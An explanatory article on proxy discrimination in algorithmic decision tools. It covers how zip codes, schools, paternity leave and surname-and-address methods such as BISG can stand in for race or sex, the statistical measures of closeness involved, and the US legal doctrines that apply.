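# Proxy variables in algorithmic decision tools: perfect and imperfect substitutes for race, sex and other protected traits

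## What a proxy variable is, and why leaving out race or sex does not remove it

A proxy variable is a piece of data that stands in for another. In discrimination law, and in the research on algorithms that borrows from it, the term refers more narrowly to a facially neutral input that can take the place of a protected trait. Protected traits are characteristics, such as race, sex, age and marital status, whose use in decisions the law restricts. An input is facially neutral if it does not name a protected trait. Zip codes are facially neutral, but in a city where Black and white families live in different districts, they provide a good deal of information about race.

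Developers of scoring software usually try to keep a model from using protected traits by leaving them out of its data. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness". *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, by the computer scientist Michael Tschantz (2022), reports that the approach has little support among researchers, because machine learning can in effect reconstruct the missing trait from the remaining data.

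### What goes into a score and what comes out

A scoring model turns facts about a person into a number. To build one, a developer collects records of past cases. Each record holds the facts available at the time of the decision (the inputs) and the later outcome the developer wants to predict (the target), such as whether a borrower repaid. In training, a learning algorithm adjusts the weight on each input until the inputs together predict the past outcomes as closely as possible. The developer then applies the finished model to new people, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

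Earnest Operations, an American company that refinanced student debt, used a model to score applicants and gave better loan terms to those with higher scores. Until September 2017, one of the model's inputs was the US Department of Education's average default rate for loans associated with the applicant's college. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* that settled the Massachusetts Attorney General's case against the company, this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). People had chosen the early model's inputs and weights by hand, based on hypotheses about who would default, so the problem can arise without machine learning.

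An employer might build a promotion model the same way, using performance ratings, sales figures and days of absence to predict later job performance. A university might use school grades, test scores and home address to predict how well an applicant will do in the first year. In each case the model produces a score or a ranking, and someone sets a cutoff.

The legal scholar Frank Fagan (2025) gives examples from lending, employment and admissions in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*. A lender's model that excludes race may turn down applicants because they attended a particular high school, which may correlate closely with race. A promotion model that excludes sex may give lower scores to employees who take paternity leave, which in practice means giving lower scores to men. An admissions committee that ignores race may consider zip codes, which a bank or an employer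 can use just as easily. Paternity leave identifies an employee's sex almost without error, while a zip code only makes it more or less likely that a person is of a particular race.

Complaints about proxies come from both sides of American politics. Fagan's admissions committee uses zip code, high school and parental income to admit more minority students after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based admissions. In August 2026 the US Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of a similar practice. The alleged stand-ins for race were personal essays and whether an applicant was the first in the family to attend college, according to AP's *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026). Duke replied that it was reviewing the department's letter and was committed to following the law.

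Tschantz distinguishes a proxy's capacity from its use. "Zip code is a proxy for race" is a claim about capacity, which is the degree to which someone could accurately infer a person's race from the zip code in a given population. "The credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is a claim about proxy use, meaning that the zip code helps to produce the model's score. Capacity can exist without use, as when a bank's database contains a column that reveals every applicant's sex but the model puts no weight on it. Capacity alone is easy to find, and Tschantz warns that there are so many ways to measure an association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag a great many inputs that track the trait only weakly.

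### How the trait comes back

Protected traits often help predict what banks and employers want to know. In the draft paper *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), law professor Deborah Hellman stresses that the law restricts the use of race and sex even when relying on them would be rational, not only when it would be prejudiced. A model that leaves out a predictive trait therefore lacks useful information, and any input that supplies part of that information will improve its predictions.

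Suppose that 90 percent of loan applicants from racial group A repay their loans and 80 percent from group B do, and that the high school an applicant attended has no effect of its own on repayment. Nine in ten East High graduates belong to group B, compared with one in ten at West High. If the bank deletes race from its data, East High graduates will still repay at a rate of 81 percent (nine-tenths of 80 plus one-tenth of 90), and West High graduates at 89 percent. A model that predicts repayment from school alone will therefore score East High graduates eight points lower, and its scores will accurately reflect the two schools' repayment rates.

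Now suppose the bank deletes the school too, leaving zip codes, which separate the groups a little less sharply. One area is 80 percent group B and the other is 20 percent. Repayment rates are 82 percent in the first area and 88 percent in the second, so the model uses zip code and scores the two areas six points apart. More than half of the original ten-point difference remains after both deletions. Some people also fare worse than they would have under a model that used race directly. The group A graduate of East High would have scored 90 under that model, but got 81 when the school stood in for race.

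This process doesn't require a motive, because training a system for a task such as predicting repayment selects whatever features help with the prediction. Hellman's examples are zip codes and attendance at Wellesley, a women's college. If the law banned both as inputs, the system would use other features that correlate with race and sex, perhaps slightly less closely, and if the law banned those, there would be others.

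Several variables can form a joint proxy, which reveals a trait even though none of them does so alone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on data bias and the EU's AI Act, contrasts the name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, with a browsing history, which reveals it only through a combination of visits. Reviewers who check inputs one at a time will tend to miss a joint proxy because each one looks harmless.

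In a toy example from Fagan, a bank may not refuse loans on the ground of marital status, but divorced people default more often. The bank records changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, and these two inputs explain all the variation in default, half each. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all the variation and the other two inputs explain none, because they predicted default only through their association with divorce. Economists call this effect omitted-variable bias. When a model leaves out a variable that matters, the variables correlated with it pick up its explanatory power.

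In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz (2020) argue that more data mostly makes this problem worse. A human analyst starts from a hunch about causes and tests a few variables, so a supervisor can catch the obvious proxies, especially zip code. A learning algorithm searches all the available data without a theory of why any variable is predictive. If the intuitive proxies are removed, it uses less intuitive ones that nobody thought to check. In one of their examples, a life insurer's model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group concerned with testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. The insurer may not know that group membership affects the price, let alone that it does so because members are more likely to carry the variants.

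Prince and Schwarcz call the outcome "virtually inevitable" only where the trait carries predictive information that the other available data cannot capture more directly, as with genetic risk of disease. Where a trait predicts the target only because it tracks something the bank could measure, they think the danger is at its lowest, and better data can even reduce it. In the East High example, if the ten-point gap between the groups came entirely from differences in income, and the bank had accurate incomes on file, the school would add no information and training would give it no weight. Lower-income applicants would still score lower, and there would still be more of them in group B. Deleting the trait therefore does nothing to prevent a proxy from taking over, but it does not guarantee that one will.

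### The other meaning of "proxy"

People who build models also use "proxy" in a different sense, for a measurable quantity that stands in for a target they cannot observe. Tschantz gives the example of a parole board that wants to know who will reoffend. No database records this, because some offenders are never arrested and some convictions are false, so the board's analyst predicts reconviction instead. This kind of proxy is on the output side of the model, where it replaces the outcome of interest.

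The best-known example is a commercial tool that American hospitals used to pick out patients for extra care, examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Its developers excluded race from the inputs and had the tool predict medical spending, on the plausible theory that sicker people cost more. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the scores badly understated Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, which the researchers attributed to barriers to care and to differences in how Black patients and the health system interact.

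To test a remedy, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data, still without race, and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Searching the inputs for stand-ins for race would have missed the source of the problem, which was the choice of target. The law of proxy discrimination concerns the other kind of proxy, an input that replaces a protected trait, although a single model can have both problems.

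### Redlining

Concern about neutral-looking inputs is much older than machine learning. In the United States it goes back to redlining, the practice of denying people credit because of where they live even if they personally qualify. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023), the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, avoided neighborhoods that were or might become Black from its first year, 1934, and its 1938 manual warned underwriters of "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) summarizes a study of more than 16,000 loans, which found that the Administration largely shut out Black homeowners, while a sister agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, lent to them roughly in proportion to their numbers. Popular accounts tend to blame the Corporation's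 color-coded maps, but the study found that it had made 90 percent of its loans before its mapping began. The Administration's manual discussed race openly, but Prince and Schwarcz describe how, once statutes barred lenders and insurers from considering race, many disguised their discrimination by refusing to serve Black districts and giving other reasons for it. Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

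### Treatment and impact

A lender who draws a line around a Black district to avoid Black borrowers intends to discriminate, but a lender whose model arrives at the same line by minimizing defaults may not. The law distinguishes these cases. In the United States, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, while disparate impact means a neutral practice that burdens one group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. The European terms are direct and indirect discrimination. The American idea of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court read the federal employment statute as covering "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

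In practice, disparate treatment by race or sex carries a heavy burden of justification, and Hellman describes the burden for disparate impact as considerably easier to meet. Fagan imagines a fashion house that hires the ten most skilled designers who apply, none of whom belongs to a protected group. It can defend itself by showing that it needs skilled designers, unless someone can point to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that serves the same aim but burdens the group less. This defense would not help a fashion house that hired by race. Hellman notes that the contrast between the two categories is less stark outside the United States.

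Specialists place the use of proxies under both disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), by Nirek Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart but writes in a personal capacity, defines disparate treatment broadly enough to cover decisions that use proxies. Prince and Schwarcz class proxy discrimination as a form of disparate impact, and count it as disparate treatment when the decision-maker chose the proxy on purpose. Hellman sees the label itself as contested, because calling a neutral trait a proxy, in the sense that matters for law, means saying that courts should treat it as if it were the protected trait. If courts treat paternity leave as sex in the promotion model, the employer has to justify treating men worse than women, which it will rarely manage. If they do not, the employer may only have to show that leave-taking bears on performance.

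In American consumer credit, whether relying on a proxy amounts to disparate treatment now matters more than it used to. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, took the position that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). On the Bureau's reading, an applicant whom a model scores lower because of the high school they attended has a claim under the Act only if relying on the school amounts to disparate treatment by race. Massachusetts had based its complaint about college default rates partly on disparate impact, the theory the Bureau has dropped.

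## Perfect substitutes: variables that identify the protected trait without error

The case for treating a neutral variable like race or sex is simplest when the variable identifies race or sex without error. Fagan calls two variables perfect substitutes when the presence of one always predicts the presence of the other. For an employer, using a perfect substitute for sex is statistically the same as using sex. Fahrenheit and Celsius are perfect substitutes because they give the same information on two scales. Separate facts about people rarely match so well, and Fagan expects near-perfect substitutes to be more common than perfect ones.

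This definition does not specify whether the prediction must work in both directions. Sometimes the trait and the variable each predict the other, but more often the prediction works in only one direction, and only for some people.

### Prediction in both directions

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, give a formula for the two-way case. A variable X is a perfect proxy for a trait Z if there are two functions, f and g, such that

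Pr(Z = f(X)) = Pr(g(Z) = X) = 1.

The function f turns a value of the variable into a value of the trait, and g turns the trait back into the variable. Both must be right with probability 1 in the population under study. Suppose a factory assigns all its men to changing room 1 and all its women to changing room 2. Then f turns "room 1" into "man" and "room 2" into "woman", and g does the reverse, both without error. Datta and colleagues use functions instead of requiring the variable to equal the trait because labels are arbitrary. If the factory swapped the room numbers, a worker's room would still identify their sex without error.

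Datta and colleagues require g as well as f, even though f alone is enough to discover someone's sex, because a model with enough inputs nearly always contains the information needed to work out any trait. A definition that required only f would therefore rule out most machine-learned models. They illustrate this with a bank in a city that has two white zip codes and two Black ones. The bank lends in one of each. An applicant's zip code reveals their race, but the bank's rule, which checks only whether the applicant lives in one of its two areas, is unrelated to race. Requiring both f and g isolates the information the model actually uses. Similarly, if only the last digit of a zip code tracks race, the definition picks out that digit rather than the whole code.

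### Prediction in one direction

A one-way perfect substitute has a value that only people with the trait have, though not all of them have it. Fagan calls such substitutes asymmetric and points out that they are common in medicine, where a genetic marker may prove that a patient has a disease even though the reverse does not hold. Paternity leave can work in the same way. Suppose an employer has 500 men and 500 women on its staff, and its personnel records show the following:

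| | Took paternity leave | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Women | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An employee with a leave record must be a man, but an employee without one could be either sex, because the 900 employees without a record include 400 men. The leave column therefore identifies only 20 percent of the men. It does not meet either condition of the formula in Datta and colleagues' paper, because no function of the leave column gives the sex of every employee who took no leave, and no function of sex gives the leave status of every man.

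One-way substitutes are more common because they must meet fewer conditions. The leave column would be a two-way substitute only if every man had a record and no woman did. For a one-way substitute, the second condition is enough, and a single rule or biological fact can bring it about. Women's colleges, pregnancy and pension ages that differ by sex all produce one-way substitutes. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a country where same-sex couples cannot marry. A person who has only same-sex relationships there will never be married, while a straight person may be married, divorced, widowed or single.

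Two facts together can also form a one-way substitute. In another example from Weerts and colleagues, a boys' school starts to admit girls in a particular year. Attendance alone eventually stops proving that someone is a man, but attendance combined with an age above a certain limit still does, because former pupils that old attended when the school took only boys.

### How a modest correlation can hide an exact substitute

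Analysts usually look for proxies by calculating how strongly each input is associated with the trait. For two yes/no variables a standard measure is the phi coefficient, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. In the paternity-leave table it is

(100 × 500 − 400 × 0) / √(500 × 500 × 100 × 900) = 50,000 / 150,000 = 0.33.

Squaring this gives 0.11, so the leave column accounts for 11 percent of the variation in sex. Fagan writes that a perfect substitute would need to explain 100 percent of the variation in a trait. Only a two-way substitute can meet that standard, so the asymmetric substitutes that Fagan also counts as perfect would fail it, often by a wide margin.

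Phi is low here because only a tenth of the staff have a leave record, not because the leave column contains errors. When half the staff are men, 0.33 is the highest value phi can take for such a column. A second column, for overtime, marks 333 of the 500 men and 167 of the 500 women, and also has a phi of 0.33. Guessing "man" for everyone with overtime and "woman" for everyone else would be right for 666 of the 1,000 employees, while the same method applied to paternity leave would be right for only 600. Overtime is therefore the better stand-in for sex by overall accuracy, but only the leave column identifies any employee's sex with certainty, which it does for 100 people.

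More sophisticated measures have the same blind spot. Perfect prediction is too rigid a standard for practical machine learning, as Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledge in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper. They replace it with a score from 0 to 1:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z).

Here H(X, Z) is the total uncertainty about the variable and the trait together, H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the variable once the trait is known, and H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about the trait once the variable is known. A two-way perfect substitute scores 1. The paternity-leave column scores 0.08, because it is hard to predict whether a man took leave, or the sex of someone who took none.

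Weerts and colleagues found this pattern in the Adult dataset, which contains records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census and which researchers often use to test fairness methods. One column gives each person's relationship to the head of the household. Its association with sex was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this was the highest of the columns they compared. They then counted how often each combination of relationship and sex occurred, using a contingency table, and found that virtually everyone listed as a husband was male and virtually everyone listed as a wife was female.

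So "perfect" is better applied to particular values of a variable than to the whole variable. To find exact substitutes, an auditor has to check the share of people with each value who also have the trait.

### Why real records are seldom exact

The zero in the paternity-leave table depends on who may take the leave. In the United Kingdom, the father, the husband or partner of the mother or adopter (including a same-sex partner), an adopter, or an intended parent in a surrogacy may take it, according to the government's guidance page *Paternity pay and leave*. nidirect's *Statutory Paternity Pay* describes similar rules for Northern Ireland, where a mother's partner or civil partner can qualify. A woman whose wife gives birth can therefore have a record of paternity leave.

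Suppose that two of the 500 women in the table took paternity leave for this reason. There are now 102 records of paternity leave, and 98 percent of them belong to men. The column is no longer a perfect substitute even in one direction, but phi has barely moved, from 0.33 to 0.32. Correlation is therefore a poor way to tell whether a substitute is exact or has stopped being exact. A model that takes points off for paternity leave still takes them off the same 100 men, and now also off two women.

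### Single-race high schools

Fagan's main example is the high school that a university applicant attended. If all the pupils at a school are of one race, the school's name reveals the race of every applicant who went there. For applicants from mixed schools, it reveals only the odds. Fagan first supposes that the school is a perfect or near-perfect substitute for race for 20 percent of applicants, and then considers an extreme case in which only 100 of 40,000 applicants went to segregated schools. In that case, the model can sort fewer people by race in this way, but it sorts those 100 with the same certainty.

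A correlation would almost certainly miss a perfect substitute that applies to only a few applicants. If 10,000 of a university's 40,000 applicants belong to one race, and 100 of them attended schools that only members of that race attend, the correlation between race and having attended such a school is 0.09. Fagan doesn't think the small number makes the variable harmless, because the university has limited places and any points it adds or subtracts for those schools affect everyone else's chances. The university could use a separate model, without the school variable, for the 100. But it would then be assigning applicants to models according to a close substitute for race, which Fagan thinks is probably also disparate treatment.

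Fagan cites the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) to show that the 20 percent figure is plausible. GAO's *K-12 Education* (2022) found that 14 percent of public school pupils, about 7 million children, attended "almost-exclusively same-race/ethnicity schools" in 2020–21, meaning schools where at least 90 percent of pupils were of one race or ethnicity. East High, where nine in ten graduates belong to group B, would qualify. Guessing its graduates' race from the school's name would be wrong for one in ten of them. The 14 percent figure shows that close substitutes are common, but it does not show how many schools are exact ones. It also covers all grades, not just high schools.

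Based on fall 2022 counts from the federal education statistics agency, NCES (2023), about 12 percent of pupils attended schools where at least 90 percent of pupils were of their own racial or ethnic group, down from 13.6 percent in fall 2020. The fall 2022 share was 14.3 percent for white pupils, 14.2 percent for Hispanic pupils and 9.9 percent for Black pupils. In 2000, it was 43.5 percent for white pupils and 22.7 percent for Black pupils.

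Schools whose pupils are all of one race are much rarer. According to Axios' *School segregation surges 70 years after Brown v. Board ruling* (2024), the Civil Rights Project counted 551 all-white public schools in 2021, down from 5,339 in 1990. The 2021 figure is well under 1 percent of American public schools. Part of the drop may be due to a change in record-keeping. The Civil Rights Project's *The Unfinished Battle for Integration in a Multiracial America* (2024) describes how the Department of Education added a multiracial category around 2008. A school with one child in the new category no longer counts as all white, even if its pupils are the same as before.

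A small applicant pool can also make a school look like a more exact substitute for race than it is. Suppose five people apply from a school where 90 percent of pupils are of one race. If the five are a random sample of the pupils, there is a 59 percent chance that they are all of that race. The school will then be a perfect substitute in the university's data, but the next applicant from there may be of another race. Weerts and colleagues raise a similar worry about the Adult dataset, where everyone whose native country is Laos is listed as Asian or Pacific Islander, but there are only 23 such people, too few to support much of a conclusion about race and country of birth.

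### Perfect collinearity

Suppose the factory with two changing rooms gives men promotion scores that are four points lower than women's. The scores fit a rule that takes off four points for being a man, a rule that takes off four points for using room 1, and a rule that takes off two points for each. Each employee gets the same score under all three rules, so no amount of data about the factory's employees can show which rule produced the scores. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity. If an analyst includes both sex and changing room in a regression, the software will typically drop one of them or report an error, and the data can't determine which one to drop.

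Someone with access to the model can still find the answer. They can enter an invented employee, a man who uses room 2, and check the score, or they can read the code, which wouldn't exist if a manager had decided the promotions by personal judgment. Datta and colleagues argue for reading the code, because a model's decisions may not show how it reaches them. In one of their examples, a bank sorts applicants by white and Black zip codes, but hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably turn them down. The offers then have no association with race, although the program still contains a step that separates applicants by race and uses the result.

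Collinearity is also a problem in Fagan's example of the bank and its divorced borrowers, where surname changes and joint accounts together predict default perfectly, and so does marital status. In a linear model, this can happen only if some weighted sum of the two neutral inputs reproduces marital status exactly. A statistician who adds marital status to the model therefore can't tell from the data that it accounts for all of the predictive effect and the other two inputs for none. To conclude that, the statistician must assume that divorce is what leads to default. In real data, the neutral inputs would contain some errors, which would let the statistician see which variable predicts better.

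In the original paternity-leave table, the problem is confined to the leave-takers. If the 400 men who took no leave score as well as the women, and the 100 who took leave score lower, then the model is not penalizing men in general. But we cannot tell from the scores whether it penalizes anyone who takes leave or only men who do, because no woman took any. A column headed "took leave" would be identical to one headed "man who took leave". The scores of the two women in the British version of the table would help distinguish these possibilities, but two people are not much evidence.

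### What closeness shows about intent

The data cannot always show whether a decision-maker acted on the trait or the substitute, so Fagan proposes inferring which it was from how close the substitute is. In one example, a university routinely rejects applicants who speak English with a foreign accent. If everyone with such an accent were born outside the United States, the accent would be a perfect substitute for foreign birth, but only one-way, because many people born abroad speak no English and so lack the accent. Fagan thinks a near-perfect relationship is more likely, because some people born overseas learn unaccented English from American parents or teachers, and supposes that accent substitutes for national origin 95 percent of the time.

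Fagan's inference requires the 95 percent to mean that 95 of every 100 applicants with an accent were born abroad, which would make accent a very close one-way substitute. If the figure instead means that guesses based on accent are right for 95 percent of all applicants, it may mean nothing. At a university where 5 percent of applicants were born abroad, someone could be right just as often by guessing that nobody was.

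On that reading, the argument is that people notice strong relationships more easily than weak ones, so a university that relies on a very close substitute probably knows it is standing in for the protected trait. The suspicion grows if the university keeps using the substitute after somebody points out the connection. Fagan traces the idea to the Supreme Court's remark in *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), quoted in the paper: "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." The Court was describing activities that are irrational to target and that one class of people engages in exclusively or predominantly. Hardly anyone would tax yarmulkes except to target Jews, whereas a university can have other reasons for considering an applicant's high school.

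Fagan deals with those other reasons by elimination. If test scores and grades, which are less closely related to race, would predict academic success just as well without the high school variable, then the variable adds only a way to screen by race. A university that knowingly keeps it is then discriminating on purpose. Fagan suggests that applicants could then claim disparate treatment as well as disparate impact.

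The weakest step in this argument is inferring knowledge of a substitute from its closeness to the trait. That inference is plausible for accents, which people can hear, and for paternity leave, where the name of the record reveals the person's sex. It is much less plausible for a model that covers thousands of high schools, where 100 applicants from single-race schools produce a correlation of 0.09. An exact substitute can be very hard to notice, especially if it consists of several variables that nobody has thought to combine. In such cases a court can infer almost nothing about what the university knew from the closeness of the substitute, and the applicants would need other evidence, such as an audit that the university had read.

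Knowledge of the connection is also not enough by itself to show a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a preference for veterans although 98 to 99 percent of the veterans in the relevant population were men. The Court asked whether the state had adopted the policy "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. Massachusetts almost certainly knew that most veterans were men, but it wanted to favor veterans, and no variable less closely tied to sex would have identified them. Fagan's process of elimination would therefore have failed in *Feeney*, so the decision does not contradict the full argument. It does rule out a shorter version in which a close substitute and a user's knowledge of the connection are enough to show a discriminatory purpose.

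The elimination works only if the user knows that the variable reveals the trait and that the model would do as well without it. The employer with the paternity-leave column certainly knows the first. If it wants to account for time away from work, it could count all days of absence, which would include leave taken by women. If it has tested this and found that total absence predicts performance equally well, it would have trouble explaining why it still deducts points for paternity leave. If it never ran the test, it may have kept the column out of habit or because the software came that way, which is careless but not the same as wanting to penalize men. If an employee ran the comparison and sent the employer the results, the employer could no longer use that excuse.

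## Imperfect substitutes: how closely zip codes, schools and other data track race and sex

Most variables that track a protected trait do so with errors. A bank that knows an applicant's zip code can guess the applicant's race better than a bank that doesn't, but it will often be wrong. Fagan calls such variables imperfect substitutes, a label that covers everything from a school where 99 percent of pupils are of one race to a hobby slightly more popular with women. Anyone arguing about a particular variable therefore needs a number for how closely it tracks the trait. Analysts use several measures, which can give quite different impressions of the same data.

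### Correlation and R-squared

Fagan supposes that the strength of applicants' accents has a correlation of 0.36 with their national origin, and warns against reading this as a 36 percent increase in the likelihood of a particular origin. A correlation coefficient describes how closely two variables move together. An analyst has to run a regression or compare shares directly to learn how much one changes the odds of the other. In the earlier table, paternity leave had a correlation of only 0.33 with sex, but knowing that an employee had taken it raised the probability that the employee was a man from 44 percent to 100 percent.

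Fagan then imagines a regression that predicts national origin from accent strength with an R-squared, or share of variation explained, of 22 percent. This figure and the correlation of 0.36 are both invented and come from separate illustrations. In a simple linear regression, R-squared is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.36 would give an R-squared of 13 percent.

R-squared also has a practical meaning for a bank that deletes race from its data. Suppose again that group A repays at a rate of 90 percent and group B at 80, and that the groups are equal in size, as are East High and West High. Race and school then have a correlation of 0.8 and an R-squared of 0.64. If the bank scores applicants by school alone, group A averages 88.2 and group B averages 81.8. The gap between the groups is now 6.4 points, which is 64 percent of the original ten. Zip code, which separates the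 groups 80 to 20, has an R-squared of 0.36 and leaves a gap of 3.6 points. In general,

gap in average scores = R-squared × gap in repayment rates,

as long as the substitute predicts repayment only through race and the scores match the true repayment rates.

An imperfect substitute therefore reproduces part of the difference between groups. R-squared does not show who is affected. Compared with a model that used race directly, group A graduates of East High lose nine points, and group B graduates of West High gain nine.

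### Mutual information and trained guessers

Correlation works poorly for variables such as occupation, whose categories have no natural order. Mutual information avoids this problem. It measures how much uncertainty about the trait disappears once the variable is known:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X),

where H is uncertainty, as in the 0-to-1 score from Datta and colleagues. A result of zero means that the variable reveals nothing about the trait.

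Another approach is to train a model to predict the trait and see how well it does. Weerts and colleagues recommend this for sets of variables, and advise auditors to use the same type of model as the one under review, so that the test can detect any pattern that model could. The economists Bertrand and Kamenica (2018) apply the same idea to culture in *Coming Apart?*, defining the cultural distance between two groups as how well an algorithm can infer a person's group from their media habits, purchases, use of time or social attitudes.

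The simplest measure of such a model is accuracy, the share of people it classifies correctly. But a model can score well on accuracy by guessing the larger group for everyone, so many researchers prefer the area under the curve (AUC). For sex, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

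### One column, five answers

The score of 0.271 that Weerts and colleagues found for household relationship and sex in the Adult census data is mutual information, and their score for native country and race is 0.094. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1. But their counts produce 0.271 only if the formula uses natural logarithms, and on that scale even a column that revealed everyone's sex would score just 0.635, the total uncertainty about sex in this dataset. The relationship column thus provides 43 percent of the information it could possibly provide. The same counts give the other measures:

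| Measure | Household relationship as a guide to sex |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.271, out of a possible 0.635 |
| R-squared | 42 percent |
| Accuracy of the best guess | 77 percent (67 percent for always guessing "male") |
| AUC | 0.86 |
| People in a category that almost always identifies sex | 45 percent |

As the last row shows, the column identifies sex almost perfectly for people listed as husbands or wives. They make up 22,047 of the 48,842 people, and the listed sex is the unexpected one in just four cases. Among the others, 77 percent of those listed as unmarried are women, and the remaining categories are close to evenly split. All the other measures average the near-certain cases with the uninformative ones. Accuracy, for example, is only ten points better than blind guessing, which could make the column look like a weak proxy.

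Native country scores low for a similar reason. About nine in ten people in the data were born in the United States, and 88 percent of those were white, so knowing someone's native country usually helps little in predicting their race, though it may help more for the few born in Laos.

These scores also depend on who is in the data. The Adult dataset contains more than eight husbands for every wife, a ratio that does not match the United States population in 1994. Tschantz describes a hiring model that uses a variable strongly correlated with the protected trait in the United States and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia or the world as a whole. If the vendor markets the model worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it is hard to say which correlation matters, though the Atlanta figure seems the most relevant because it describes the people the model actually scores.

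### Surname and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method designed to detect discrimination, produces the most thoroughly tested estimates of race. Researchers and regulators use it because American lenders outside the mortgage market generally do not record applicants' race. The method starts with the racial makeup of everyone in the country who has the applicant's surname, then adjusts it based on where the applicant lives.

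The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), a paper by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, works through the case of a person named Smith in California. Nationally, 22.22 percent of Smiths are Black and 73.35 percent are white. California is home to 6.03 percent of the country's Black adults and 7.91 percent of its white adults. BISG multiplies each group's share of the surname by the share of that group living in the area, then divides by the total across all six racial and ethnic categories:

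P(Black | Smith, California) = (0.2222 × 0.0603) / 0.0806 = 16.6 percent.

In practice the Bureau used much smaller areas than a state. A distinctive surname can strongly indicate race or ethnicity even when the location is as broad as a zip code. In an example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a person named Diaz in zip code 90403 has an 81 percent probability of being Hispanic and a 13 percent probability of being white.

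The Bureau tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applicants from 2011 and 2012 whose race and ethnicity lenders had recorded. It compared BISG with estimates from address alone and surname alone, and calculated how strongly each correlated with the recorded group:

| Group | Address only | Surname only | Both (BISG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Hispanic | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
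| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Address predicts whether an applicant is Black better than surname does, but surname is much better at predicting whether an applicant is Hispanic or Asian. Neither helps much in identifying American Indian or multiracial applicants, for whom even the estimate that combines the two has a correlation of 0.06 or less. Zhang, an economist at a federal bank regulator, also found in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (2018) that BISG, which combines surname and address, predicted mortgage applicants' reported race best.

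Address explains about 34 percent of the variation in whether an applicant is Black, and address and surname together explain 49 percent, based on the squared correlations. If race itself predicted default, a model using only addresses could reproduce roughly a third of the resulting gap between Black and other applicants, and a model using both addresses and surnames could reproduce about half. Zip codes would generally explain less than these addresses, because the Bureau located most applicants by census block group, which is a smaller area.

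The same estimates look far better by AUC, which was 0.90 for Black applicants with address alone and 0.95 with BISG. AUC measures only how well the estimates rank people, regardless of how rare the group is. Only 6.2 percent of these applicants were Black, so even a small error rate among the other 94 percent produces many false matches.

BISG's estimates are also much more certain for some people than for others. Of the 6,526 applicants it rated at least 90 percent likely to be Hispanic, 90 percent were recorded as Hispanic. For these people, name and address are a close substitute for ethnicity. But BISG rated 15 percent of Hispanic applicants less than 10 percent likely to be Hispanic, so a lender who used it to single out Hispanic applicants would have missed them.

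### Whom the estimates get wrong

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and location, can misclassify some racial groups more often than others. In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2024) applied BISG to the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race. They used surname, census tract and party registration to assign each voter to the most probable group. The overall error rate was about 15 percent in both states, but in Florida the method mislabeled 6.7 percent of white voters and 33.5 percent of Black voters.

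For Black voters, the error rate rose steeply with neighborhood income, reaching close to 50 percent in tracts with median incomes between $50,000 and $60,000 and nearly 100 percent in the richest tracts. Argyle and Barber explain that Black and white Americans share many surnames, such as Brown and Johnson, so the method has to rely on the neighborhood. It therefore tends to mislabel people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbors.

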